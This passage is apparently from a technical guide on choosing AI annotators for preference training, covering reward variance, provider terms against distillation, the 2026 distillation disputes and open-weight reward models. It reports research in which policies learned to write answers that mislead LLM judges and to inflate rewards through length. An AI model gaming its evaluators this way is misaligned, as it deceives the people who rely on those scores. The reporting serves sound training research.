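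All these experiments include at least one weak annotator. The choice seems to matter even less between strong annotators. *Tulu 3* compared five models as annotators, using the same answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The policies trained on their labels scored similarly, with the one trained on GPT-4o's labels slightly ahead.

Results differ when the policy trains against the annotator for a long time. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as their standard of quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 annotators, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on its scores and also used it to evaluate the finished policies. One group of annotators scored immediately, while the other learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. On a fixed test set, the two groups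 agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well.

Annotators that reasoned produced very different policies from those that did not. When the annotator did not reason, the policy's scores from it kept rising while its scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. A policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning annotator scored well with gpt-oss-120b, while one trained with a 14-billion-parameter annotator that did not reason scored badly. But much of the higher-scoring policy's success came from learning to write answers that mislead language models acting as judges, including ones stronger than its annotator.

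Reasoning also took a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to host the annotator, as many as they used to train the policy, and a full run took about 120 hours. The annotator alone therefore used about 3,840 GPU-hours.

The type of training probably explains the difference from the earlier experiments. When an annotator labels a fixed set of answers once, its weaknesses affect only those answers. In a long reinforcement learning run, the policy keeps producing new answers and gets rewarded for any that exploit a weakness. An annotator that is good enough for an offline dataset may therefore fail in an online run.

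### Why accurate labels may not help

A wrong label does more harm when the two answers differ more in quality. Swapping the labels on an excellent answer and a useless one teaches the policy to prefer the useless one, but when the answers are nearly equal, it hardly matters which one the annotator picks.

In the data of Tao and Li, the 125-million-parameter annotator disagreed with the human label on 39.4% of pairs, which sounds disastrous. But where the two agreed, the evaluator scored the chosen answer 2.27 points above the rejected one on average. Where they disagreed, the annotator's choice was only 0.36 points worse than the alternative. The average advantage of the chosen answer over the whole dataset is therefore

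$$0.606 \times 2.27 - 0.394 \times 0.36 \approx 1.23$$

Human labels gave an average advantage of 1.52. The small annotator's labels gave about 80% of that, even though they differed from the human labels on two pairs in five. In 44% of these disagreements, the evaluator agreed with the small annotator. These pairs were also difficult for GPT-4. When Tao and Li asked it about the same pair ten times, its most common verdict made up 84% of its answers on pairs where the small annotator and people agreed, and 66% where they disagreed.

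Their results also show that the policy's score does not depend on the labels alone. A policy trained only on the pairs where the annotator contradicted people still scored 1.79 points above the untrained model, while the full set of weak labels gave a gain of 2.61. Before DPO, each policy went through supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, which probably explains much of the gain. This kind of experiment can make annotators look more alike than they are, because every policy benefits from imitating reasonable answers.

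If errors gather on close pairs, training can give those pairs less weight. Afzali and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by the annotator's confidence:

$$C = 2\,\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 1$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the annotator's scores for the chosen and rejected answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the DPO loss. A score difference of 0.2 gives a weight of about 0.10, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.76. With this weighting, OPT-125M's labels on summaries improved from 50.0% to 58.2%, ahead of the human labels' 55.2%. Some of that improvement comes from the different way the weighted method trains its annotator. In tests on dialogue, this training raised average agreement with human labels from 54.9% to 64.8%. Confidence also helped when the annotator was kept the same, as training on only the 30% of pairs it was most confident about worked better than training on all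 of them.

So far this concerns labels that say which answer is better. In reinforcement learning the size of the score matters as well, and here Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, provide a theory. Their central quantity is reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model $r$ puts the answers that the policy is likely to write:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi_\theta}\left[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\right]$$

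The two answers $y$ and $y'$ are independent samples from the policy $\pi_\theta$ for the prompt $x$. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that score above the policy's average and lowers the rest. If all the likely answers get nearly the same score, there is almost nothing to raise or lower, even when the scores are in perfect order. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to

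$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta}}[r(x,y)]\right)^{-1/3}$$

with the variance taken for the policy at the start of training and averaged over the prompts.

Suppose the policy is equally likely to write three answers about the dense bread, and that their true order, from best to worst, is A, B, C. One reward model ranks them correctly, with scores of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, and keeps scores near zero for nonsense that this policy never writes. A second scores them 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, which reverses B and C. But the second model's scores have 1,300 times the variance, so the minimum training time is about eleven times as long with the first model. The second model also pushes the policy strongly towards A, the best answer.

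A reward model's accuracy doesn't determine the variance of its scores. In theory, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast if it gives a high score to one good answer. Variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that separates a weak policy's answers may give nearly identical scores to a better policy's answers, so no single ranking of reward models holds for every policy.

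Razin and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a strong public reward model as the ground truth. They trained several weaker reward models and also made a perfectly accurate one whose scores were close together. After one pass through the data, the policy's true improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and the artificial one lowers the correlation for accuracy. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, because a policy trained on an inaccurate reward model stops improving sooner and may get worse.

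An earlier result from Lee and colleagues fits this theory. They compared two prompts for the same large annotator. One prompt's labels agreed with people slightly more often (78.0% against 76.1%), and raters preferred the policy trained using them in 59% of direct comparisons. Yet the reward model trained on those labels was less accurate (74.2% against 77.9%). They did not measure variance, so the theory is only a possible explanation.

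The proof covers reinforcement learning with a reward model and does not apply directly to DPO, which uses only the order of the two answers. A pair with scores of 0.52 and 0.51 influences the policy as much as one with 0.9 and 0.2, unless developers add a weight like the one Afzali and colleagues use or leave out close pairs. Poor separation therefore harms DPO by making the labels unreliable, since an annotator that barely distinguishes two answers will often put them in the wrong order.

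### Better labels or better answers

Replacing an old dataset usually means changing both the annotator and the models that wrote the answers. For Olmo 3, the developers updated the UltraFeedback pipeline by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the annotator and using newer models to write the answers. They expected the new data to improve on the preference data for OLMo 2, the previous version. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter policy, with AlpacaEval separated from the average of the other eight benchmarks.

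| Preference data | AlpacaEval | Other eight benchmarks | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 23.8 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 data | 35.2 | 58.1 | 55.5 |
| New annotator and new answer writers | 47.5 | 56.4 | 55.4 |
| The same, always including weak writers | 44.4 | 57.8 | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer as rejected | 47.0 | 58.7 | 57.4 |

The update left the overall average unchanged because a 12-point rise on AlpacaEval offset falls on most of the other benchmarks. That rise is open to doubt, since AlpacaEval's GPT-4 evaluator may favour the kinds of responses that a related annotator model selects.

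The developers think the new answer writers were all so good that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed, so this result does not show that GPT-4.1 was a worse annotator. The last two rows support this explanation. With GPT-4.1 still labelling, adding weak writers and always rejecting the worst answer raised the average by 2 points. Pairs ordered by model size alone, without any annotator, scored 57.6.

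Pan and colleagues built altered versions of UltraFeedback and found that the quality of the chosen answer mattered more than the gap in quality between the two answers. With the chosen answer fixed, changing the gap moved results by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. This is compatible with the Olmo table, where the last step mainly worsened the rejected answers and added 1.1 points. A larger gap helps a little, and probably helps most when the gap was close to zero to begin with.

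Good answers alone are not enough either. The Olmo developers fine-tuned a reasoning model on answers from the stronger Qwen3 32B, and its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. They suspect the model had already trained on better examples. When they instead used the same answers as the chosen responses in preference pairs, with a tiny Qwen model's answers as the rejected ones, the average rose to 72.9, though no annotator had compared the answers.

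Judging the value of a strong annotator therefore requires knowing who wrote the answers. In UltraFeedback, for instance, GPT-4 rated the answers and also wrote some of them, so a policy that improves after training on this data may have learned as much from GPT-4's answers as from its judgement. The five-annotator test for *Tulu 3* avoids this problem by keeping the answers fixed.

### Choosing by task

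An open-weight annotator should be enough for summaries and ordinary chat if training is offline and the answers differ clearly in quality. In the earlier example, using one saves about $1,600 on 60,000 pairs.

When the right verdict depends on a particular group's taste, as with advertising or a company's house style, human labels from the task are more useful than a larger model. Tao and Li's small annotator came very close to matching full human labelling after training on about 12,500 human labels. At a dollar each, those labels would cost $12,500, about seven times what the frontier model would cost in the offline example. Training a small annotator makes financial sense if suitable human labels are already public, or if an online run needs more than a million judgements.

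For mathematics and code, a program that checks the result is better than any annotator. Without one, the annotator probably has to be able to solve the problems itself, or it will tend to reward answers that only look correct.

A long online run justifies the strongest annotator a team can afford, preferably one that reasons before it decides, because the policy has thousands of steps to learn to exploit the annotator's weaknesses. Published accuracy scores are a poor guide because they are usually measured on other models' answers. A better test is to sample two answers from the current policy for each of a few hundred prompts and have the annotator judge each pair in both orders. If its verdict often changes with the order, it cannot reliably tell these answers apart, and the team will need a stronger annotator or more varied answers.

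If two annotators pass, a team can have each label the same few thousand pairs and train a small policy on each set. The evaluator should be unrelated to either annotator, because conclusions can shift with the model that labels or evaluates (*Random Is Hard to Beat*, 2026). The cheaper annotator is the right choice unless the more expensive one produces a clearly better policy.

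## Permission to use a stronger model, and losing access to it

A team may not be allowed to use the annotator model that performs best in its trial. Before sending any data, the team needs to know whether the provider allows preference training on the model's labels, whether it serves the team's country, what it does with the data, and when it plans to retire the model.

### What the terms say

The rules are usually spread over several documents. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also bind the customer to a usage policy, a list of supported regions and terms for particular services. OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement has a similar structure. The table gives the main points of both.

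| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May the customer train competing models? | Only with Anthropic's express approval | No, apart from two exceptions |
| Where may the customer use the service? | Supported countries and regions | Supported countries and territories |
| Does the provider train on the customer's data? | No | Only if the customer agrees |
| How can access end? | 30 days' notice without a reason, or suspension for a suspected breach | 30 days to remedy a serious breach, or suspension for any breach, possibly without warning |

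Regional limits can depend on who owns a company as well as where it is located. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

Confidentiality matters more in annotation than in most uses, because the provider receives every prompt along with two answers from an unreleased policy. Prompts taken from real conversations may contain personal data, and both agreements make the customer responsible for having the right to send them. OpenAI promises to delete a customer's content within 30 days of the agreement ending, unless the law requires it to keep the content or the content breaches its restrictions. Those restrictions include the ban on competing models, so the promise might not cover labels that are in dispute.

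Providers list model retirement dates in their technical documentation. Their terms can also change. Anthropic's changes take effect 30 days after it posts them and do not apply retroactively, so a team should keep a dated copy of the terms under which it collected its labels.

### Whether the terms cover labels

Neither agreement mentions preference labels, but both probably cover them. Anthropic forbids customers from accessing its services to train competing models, whether its own model writes answers or judges them. OpenAI forbids using "Output" for this purpose, and defines Output as whatever its services return in response to the customer's input. If the annotator compares the two answers about dense bread and returns only the number 1, that number is Output.

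Neither agreement defines "competing". A general assistant sold to the public clearly competes with Claude or ChatGPT, while a model that sorts an insurer's claims probably doesn't. A university's free chat model is harder to classify, because it earns nothing but people can use it instead of a paid one. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that academics commonly distil the major companies' models, which means training other models on those models' outputs or judgements, and that this is largely accepted, within limits. But providers could stop accepting it, so written approval is safer.

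OpenAI's first exception allows customers to train models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as they don't distribute or sell the models. OpenAI's *Business terms* contain the same exception. A reward model that scores answers and never leaves the company arguably qualifies. But its purpose is to train a policy, and the exception doesn't specify whether that policy may compete with OpenAI. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the policy still depends on Output from its models. A team using DPO has no separate reward model for the exception to cover.

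The second exception covers fine-tuning OpenAI's own models through its services. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI offers enterprise customers tools for distillation. This is a simple option for a team that only needs a better model to call, but the team can't keep the resulting weights.

Google's terms for its Gemini service also prohibit customers from using it to develop competing models.

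Downloaded labels are a different case, because someone who downloads UltraFeedback or the Tülu 3 data, both labelled by OpenAI models, didn't buy the labels from OpenAI. Even a team with its own OpenAI account may be free to use them, because the agreement defines Output in terms of that customer's own input. The publisher of a dataset faces more risk. Anthropic's terms, for instance, also forbid customers to support anyone else's attempt to train a competing model.

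Open-weight models usually have simpler terms. Qwen 3 235B and gpt-oss-120b, both used as annotators in experiments described earlier, have the Apache 2.0 licence, which puts no conditions on their outputs. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 allows developers to use the model's "outputs or results", a phrase broad enough to include labels, to improve other models, but anyone who distributes such a model must begin its name with "Llama". The licence for Llama 3, released three months earlier, banned using outputs to improve any other language model. A team should therefore read the licence for the exact version it uses and the terms of any company that hosts the model.

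### The disputes of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission through more than 16 million exchanges. DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 of these, and in some it had Claude grade answers against written criteria. According to Anthropic, this made Claude serve as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic evidently wants to protect Claude's judgements as well as its answers.

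DeepSeek's grading was modest in volume. The offline job priced earlier takes 120,000 calls, so all of DeepSeek's reported traffic would have been about enough for one ordinary preference dataset, and only part of that traffic was grading. Volume alone therefore doesn't distinguish the conduct Anthropic objects to from a routine labelling job. Anthropic says it looks for high volume in a few narrow areas, repetitive prompts and content that is especially useful for training. A permitted annotation job has all these features, since the same instructions accompany every pair. This is another reason to agree the work with the provider beforehand.

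In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies accused the six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, in breach of the providers' terms, and described distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy.

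Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. According to the advisory, DeepSeek collected data for its V3 and R1 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out later in 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These problems don't disprove the main accusation, but they make the advisory an unreliable source on what each model learned from which other models.

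China's Ministry of Commerce said on 9 September that the allegations lacked factual and legal grounds, and called distillation a widely used and neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. DeepSeek had answered a similar accusation the year before, when it told the reviewers of its R1 paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models.

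At the end of September, OpenAI reported a further case in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the link, as Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

Both sides agree that distillation is ordinary. Anthropic and the three agencies call it legitimate, and the leading companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes distillation that the developer has authorised from "adversarial" distillation. In practice the distinction has been loose. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert calls distilling from closed models a long-standing grey area. His institute distilled its Olmo models from both open and closed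 models, and Nvidia distilled much of its latest Nemotron models from Chinese open-weight models. When an OpenAI lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk replied that AI companies generally do such things.

Others doubt that distillation has as much effect as the companies say. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that policymakers should find out how much it contributes before they restrict it further. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 in the Chinese financial press, Anthropic found that a model trained on Claude's full written reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. The full reasoning clearly helped, but these scores don't show how well the model would have done without Claude. Some evidence suggests that the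 effect of a stronger model's labels is small, since Geng and colleagues matched the Tülu 3 result without GPT-4o's judgements.

The companies' safety argument also applies less well to labels. Anthropic warns in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that distilled models can acquire dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards. That is a serious concern when a model learns to write exploits by imitating a stronger one. But an annotator's verdicts mainly pass on its preferences, which may favour safe answers if the grading criteria include safety.

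### What the new defences mean for annotation

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that new defences had cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99%. The defences restrict access to Claude's reasoning and block attempts to extract it, and Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts. 许 reports that the blocking system wrongly stops fewer than 0.1% of requests. At that rate, a job of 120,000 calls would lose fewer than 120. An offline job can leave those pairs out, but an online run needs a way to continue when a label doesn't arrive. Anthropic now also charges for blocked requests, and says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing the distillers' business.

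OpenAI followed in November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI has also been closing thousands, and sometimes tens of thousands, of accounts a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

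These measures protect the model's reasoning more than its final verdicts, so they should have little effect on an approved job that collects only choices. Teams that want to know why the annotator preferred an answer lose more. O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it to see where an automated process went wrong. If gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning had been hidden, Liu and colleagues also could not have run the experiment described earlier, in which small annotators learned from it.

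Providers began hiding their models' reasoning well before this year's disputes. Google at first showed Gemini's reasoning to users and then stopped, probably because it feared distillation, Lambert writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Prominent early research on reasoning had relied on that text.

### Copyright and contract

Copyright law may allow training on a model's outputs even if the provider's terms forbid it. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, argues that copyright protects works by human authors, so a model's text has no copyright to infringe. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a US appeals court confirmed that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Karim adds that distillation copies a model's behaviour, and that copyright has never covered facts, systems or methods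 of operation.

The argument is even stronger for labels. A verdict of "1" or "2" contains so little expression that it would be hard to claim copyright in one even if a person had written it. A detailed critique is more expressive, but it still lacks a human author.

The providers also can't rely much on owning the outputs, because both assign the rights in them to the customer, though Anthropic does so only if the customer complies with its terms. A team can therefore own its labels and still be bound by a promise not to train a competing model on them. If it breaks that promise, the provider can close the account and claim damages for breach of contract. OpenAI's agreement normally excludes claims for lost profits, but not when the customer has broken its restrictions.

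Both agreements would send most such disputes to private arbitration. Arbitrators' decisions seldom become public precedents, so the meaning of "competing" may stay unclear for some time.

### Checking the annotator with control pairs

The September advisory recommends that providers "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, to make the data less useful. In February, Anthropic had already said it was developing similar safeguards that would not affect legitimate customers. The advisory doesn't establish that any provider alters its model's verdicts. But if one did, and mistook an approved labelling job for distillation, the annotator's verdicts would get worse without an error message.

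*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) shows that a provider can do this with written reasoning. The method changes how the model picks its words, so that its answers stay accurate but a model trained on them learns less. In a talk on the paper, Zico Kolter described a setting in which the original model still solved 80% of its problems, while the accuracy of a model trained on its text fell from 62% to about 45%. Most of the text looked reasonable, with an occasional odd phrase. Altered labels would be even harder to detect, because a reversed verdict looks like any other.

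A team can detect such a change with control pairs, a fixed set of answer pairs whose correct order it already knows. Some can pair a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. Others can pair answers to an ordinary request where several people agreed on which was better. In some pairs, the worse answer should be the longer one, to show whether the annotator is starting to favour length. The prompts should resemble those in the real job, since a change could affect only some subjects.

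The annotator judges the control pairs before the job starts, and again with every batch of new pairs, using the same instructions and settings. The control pairs never enter the training data. Even a stable annotator will change its mind on some close pairs, so what matters is whether the changes go mostly in one direction. A standard test for this is

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

where $b$ is the number of control pairs that the annotator judged correctly at the start and wrongly now, and $c$ is the number that it judged wrongly at the start and correctly now. If the annotator is only wavering, $b$ and $c$ should be about equal and $z$ should be close to 0.

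Suppose the annotator gets 450 of 500 control pairs right at the start and 425 right a week later, with $b = 40$ and $c = 15$. Then $z$ is about 3.4, which wavering alone would produce less than once in a thousand checks. A team that checks every batch will sometimes see values above 2 by chance, so 3 is a sensible threshold for stopping the job. If the job stops, all labels since the last good check are suspect. At the rates assumed earlier, each check of 500 pairs in both orders costs about $15.

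This test will miss very small changes. If the provider reversed 2% of verdicts, only about ten of the 500 pairs would change, too few to stand out. But so few wrong labels would probably do little harm to the policy.

If the control pairs give a bad result, the provider may have altered its responses deliberately, but it may also have updated the model or changed how it runs. Under its agreement, OpenAI can make periodic updates and must give notice only if they materially reduce what the service can do. Control pairs are therefore useful even to a team that no provider would suspect of distillation.

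### When the annotator retires

In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, its model for writing code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex, and that other researchers could no longer reproduce their results once it was withdrawn. After protests, OpenAI kept Codex available to researchers who applied for access.

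Preference training has the same problem. Google has retired PaLM 2, the annotator in experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues, so outside researchers cannot repeat the labelling. If a team has published its offline pairs, anyone can still train a policy on them and check the result, though nobody can extend the dataset with the same annotator. Online training needs new labels during the run, so nobody can repeat it once the annotator is retired.

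A team can reduce the damage from losing access by recording the annotator's exact version, the date, the full instructions and settings, and every verdict for both orders of the responses. Providers often update the model behind a general name, so a name such as "GPT-4o" is not precise enough if a dated version exists.

The team can also use the old annotator's verdicts on the control pairs to choose a successor. Each candidate judges the same pairs, and the team checks how often it agrees with the old annotator and whether the disagreements follow a pattern, such as a stronger preference for long answers. The team needs to collect and save the old annotator's verdicts before its retirement date. This deadline doesn't arise if the team has downloaded the annotator's weights under a permanent licence, because no provider can withdraw them.

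## Substitutes when no stronger model is available

The right replacement for a stronger annotator depends on why the team can't use one. If the provider's terms or regional limits rule it out, the team can still send data to outside companies, so any capable model with a suitable licence will do. If the stronger model is too expensive, the team can use it for only a small share of the work. Confidential data is a stricter limit, because prompts and answers may have to stay on the team's own machines.

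When the strongest model judges badly in a particular language or field, other general models may well do so too, and the team needs people who know the subject. Developers whose own policy is among the strongest models have no better model to use as an annotator, but they can use human annotators, programs that check answers, and the policy's own judgement, which a later section covers.

### Open-weight annotators

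An open-weight annotator run on the team's own hardware avoids bans, fees and disclosure. By late 2024, open models had nearly caught up with closed ones as annotators. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) lists scores on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, scored 84.0%, against 84.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 86.7% for GPT-4o. Llama was slightly ahead of GPT-4o on easy chat, but about 6 points behind on pairs where both answers were good and 5 points behind on safety. Both open and closed models have improved a great deal since then.

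Small open models can label ordinary chat, but they are poor judges of hard problems. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 81.6% on RewardBench, not far below the much larger Llama. On JudgeBench, which uses difficult questions in mathematics, code and general knowledge, it picked the right answer in both orders of presentation only 54.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

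### Reward models trained on human labels

Reward models take little compute to run because they return a score without writing any text. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B as a reward model on 6,766 human-labelled pairs, and its RewardBench score rose from 84.0% to 92.7%. Additional steps, including first training it on human ratings of single answers, raised the score to 94.1%. A version that learned to write out its reasons before choosing scored 88.1%.

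For those labels, three to five people judged each pair on a scale from "much worse" to "much better", and their raw agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.49. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements per pair, and dropped pairs where these were still far apart or averaged out to a tie. Agreement rose to 0.88, but much of that rise follows automatically from removing the disagreements. A team that collects its own labels should expect to pay for several judgements per pair and discard many of the pairs.

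Most teams can download a finished reward model instead. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes eight, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million preference pairs from public datasets. People checked a small part of the data, and language models labelled more of it, with similar human-judged pairs as examples. The largest model's weights take up about 16 gigabytes, so it fits on one ordinary data-centre GPU.

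*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with closed ones on a harder test of 1,865 prompts. In most categories, the model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The table gives the results in percent.

| Category | Skywork, 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Exact instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
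| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Several right answers | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

The small reward model beat both closed models on average. These results are from 2025, and closed models are now far stronger, so the order may have changed. Gemini was already better at judging mathematics, probably because, unlike a reward model, it can work through a problem first. JudgeBench had a similar gap in code, where the Skywork model scored 78.6% and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 100% at its highest setting.

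### How well benchmark scores predict training results

A high benchmark score is a good guide to a reward model's usefulness when the model only has to choose among finished answers. Malik and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt with one policy and used each of 113 reward models to select one, a procedure called best-of-N sampling. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. Choosing the better answer for a DPO pair is a similar task, so the scores are probably useful there too, although the researchers did not train any policies with DPO in this experiment.

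Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 policy, which averaged 54.1 across nine tasks before training. The reward models' benchmark scores identified the worst ones, but higher scores made little difference among the rest. Well-matched reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised the policy's average to about 60.

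Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped the policy. They had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was a Tülu model. Although the two share a base model and differ only in their later training, the mismatch still caused a large drop in performance. Reward models also did worse when their training prompts were unlike the policy's. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a good reward model's training recipe to the policy's own starting model, instead of downloading the top model on a leaderboard. The mismatch may matter less when the reward model only ranks answers. Lanchantin and colleagues, for instance, got large gains from DPO with a public reward model.

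Accuracy scores also do not always reflect how well a reward model resists exploitation. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores mainly by writing longer answers, while one trained with a 72-billion-parameter model kept its answers at a stable length. The larger reward model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics contest, but the choice of reward model hardly affected coding results.

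Benchmarks are worst at predicting how reward models perform in use when users' tastes differ. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares reward models' rankings on three benchmarks of personal preference with their rankings in actual use. The rank correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

### Training a small annotator for the job

A team can also improve a small open model's judgement before using it as an annotator. The method of Liang and colleagues does this with the model's own verdicts. The model judges each pair eight times, writing a short critique each time, and records −1 if it prefers the first answer and +1 if it prefers the second. A provisional label comes from

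$$\hat{y} = \operatorname{sgn}(s_{\text{now}} + s_{\text{past}})$$

where $s_{\text{now}}$ is the average of the eight verdicts, $s_{\text{past}}$ is the average of the labels this pair received in earlier rounds, and sgn keeps only the sign. Suppose five verdicts favour the first answer and three the second, so that $s_{\text{now}}$ is −0.25, but earlier labels average +0.5. The sum is +0.25, and the label goes to the second answer. Reinforcement learning then rewards verdicts that match the label and penalises the others. Matching verdicts earn a small bonus if their critiques resemble the rest.

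Training raised Qwen3-8B's average over five benchmarks from 70.9 to 73.5, while similar training on human labels raised it to 72.5. Without the memory of earlier rounds, the average fell to 70.4, below that of the untrained model. Training also made the smaller Qwen3-4B less sensitive to the order of the answers.

Liang and colleagues used human labels to choose the training pairs, although they describe this as training without human labels. They removed every pair on which the model had already matched the human verdict all eight times. A team without human labels can't copy that step. They also measured only the annotator, so it's unclear how much a policy would gain from training on its labels.

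Training on better data still gives better results. The Skywork reward model built on the same Qwen3-8B scored 2 to 8 points higher on the four benchmarks that both groups used in comparable form. Downloading it is easier and probably better for a team that only needs to model general preferences.

A team with about a thousand human labels can try to create more training data from them. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) describes a way to do this without generating any text. A language model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small second network learns the typical patterns in these lists and produces slightly altered copies. The method then pairs copies of preferred answers with rejected answers and their copies, which gives a small reward model many more examples. Tao and colleagues prove that the preferred copy still ranks above the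 rejected one if the alterations are small and the gap between the original answers was large. In their tests, the method beat having a language model write and label extra answers, and it produced the new data 18 times faster. Because the copies stay close to the original answers, they can't teach the reward model about problems that the thousand labels never covered.

### Sending the hardest pairs to people

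People can also label only the pairs that a model is likely to get wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested this on Anthropic's public dialogue dataset and on summaries of Reddit posts:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs.
3. Software sorts the pairs by how far the chosen answer's score exceeds the rejected one's.
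4. Pairs with a large lead keep their labels. In pairs where the rejected answer is far ahead, GPT-4o was probably wrong, so the software swaps the labels.
5. People judge pairs near the bottom of the list, just above the ones with swapped labels.
6. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the machine labels that look safe. The cycle then starts again.

After five rounds or fewer, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset. On dialogue, accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the pairs. On summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. The next table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the evaluator, preferred the DPO-trained policy to its fine-tuned starting model.

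| Labels for DPO | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs sent to people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with selected pairs sent to people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The selected labels were much more useful than the same number of random ones. But the human corrections came from the datasets' existing labels, so nobody had to make new judgments about difficult pairs. The accuracy figures are also surprisingly high for summaries, given how often people disagree about which summary is better. Real annotators would probably correct the labels less accurately.

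These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that errors on close pairs do little harm. This is partly because Xu and colleagues look for pairs where a label contradicts the general pattern, and those errors can be serious. They also leave out many of the uncertain pairs in the middle, and Afzali and colleagues similarly improved results by training only on confident pairs. Repetition and exclusion were essential to the method. With the same human labels but neither of these steps, accuracy on dialogue rose only from 75.0% to 75.8% over five rounds, compared with 87.7% for the full method.

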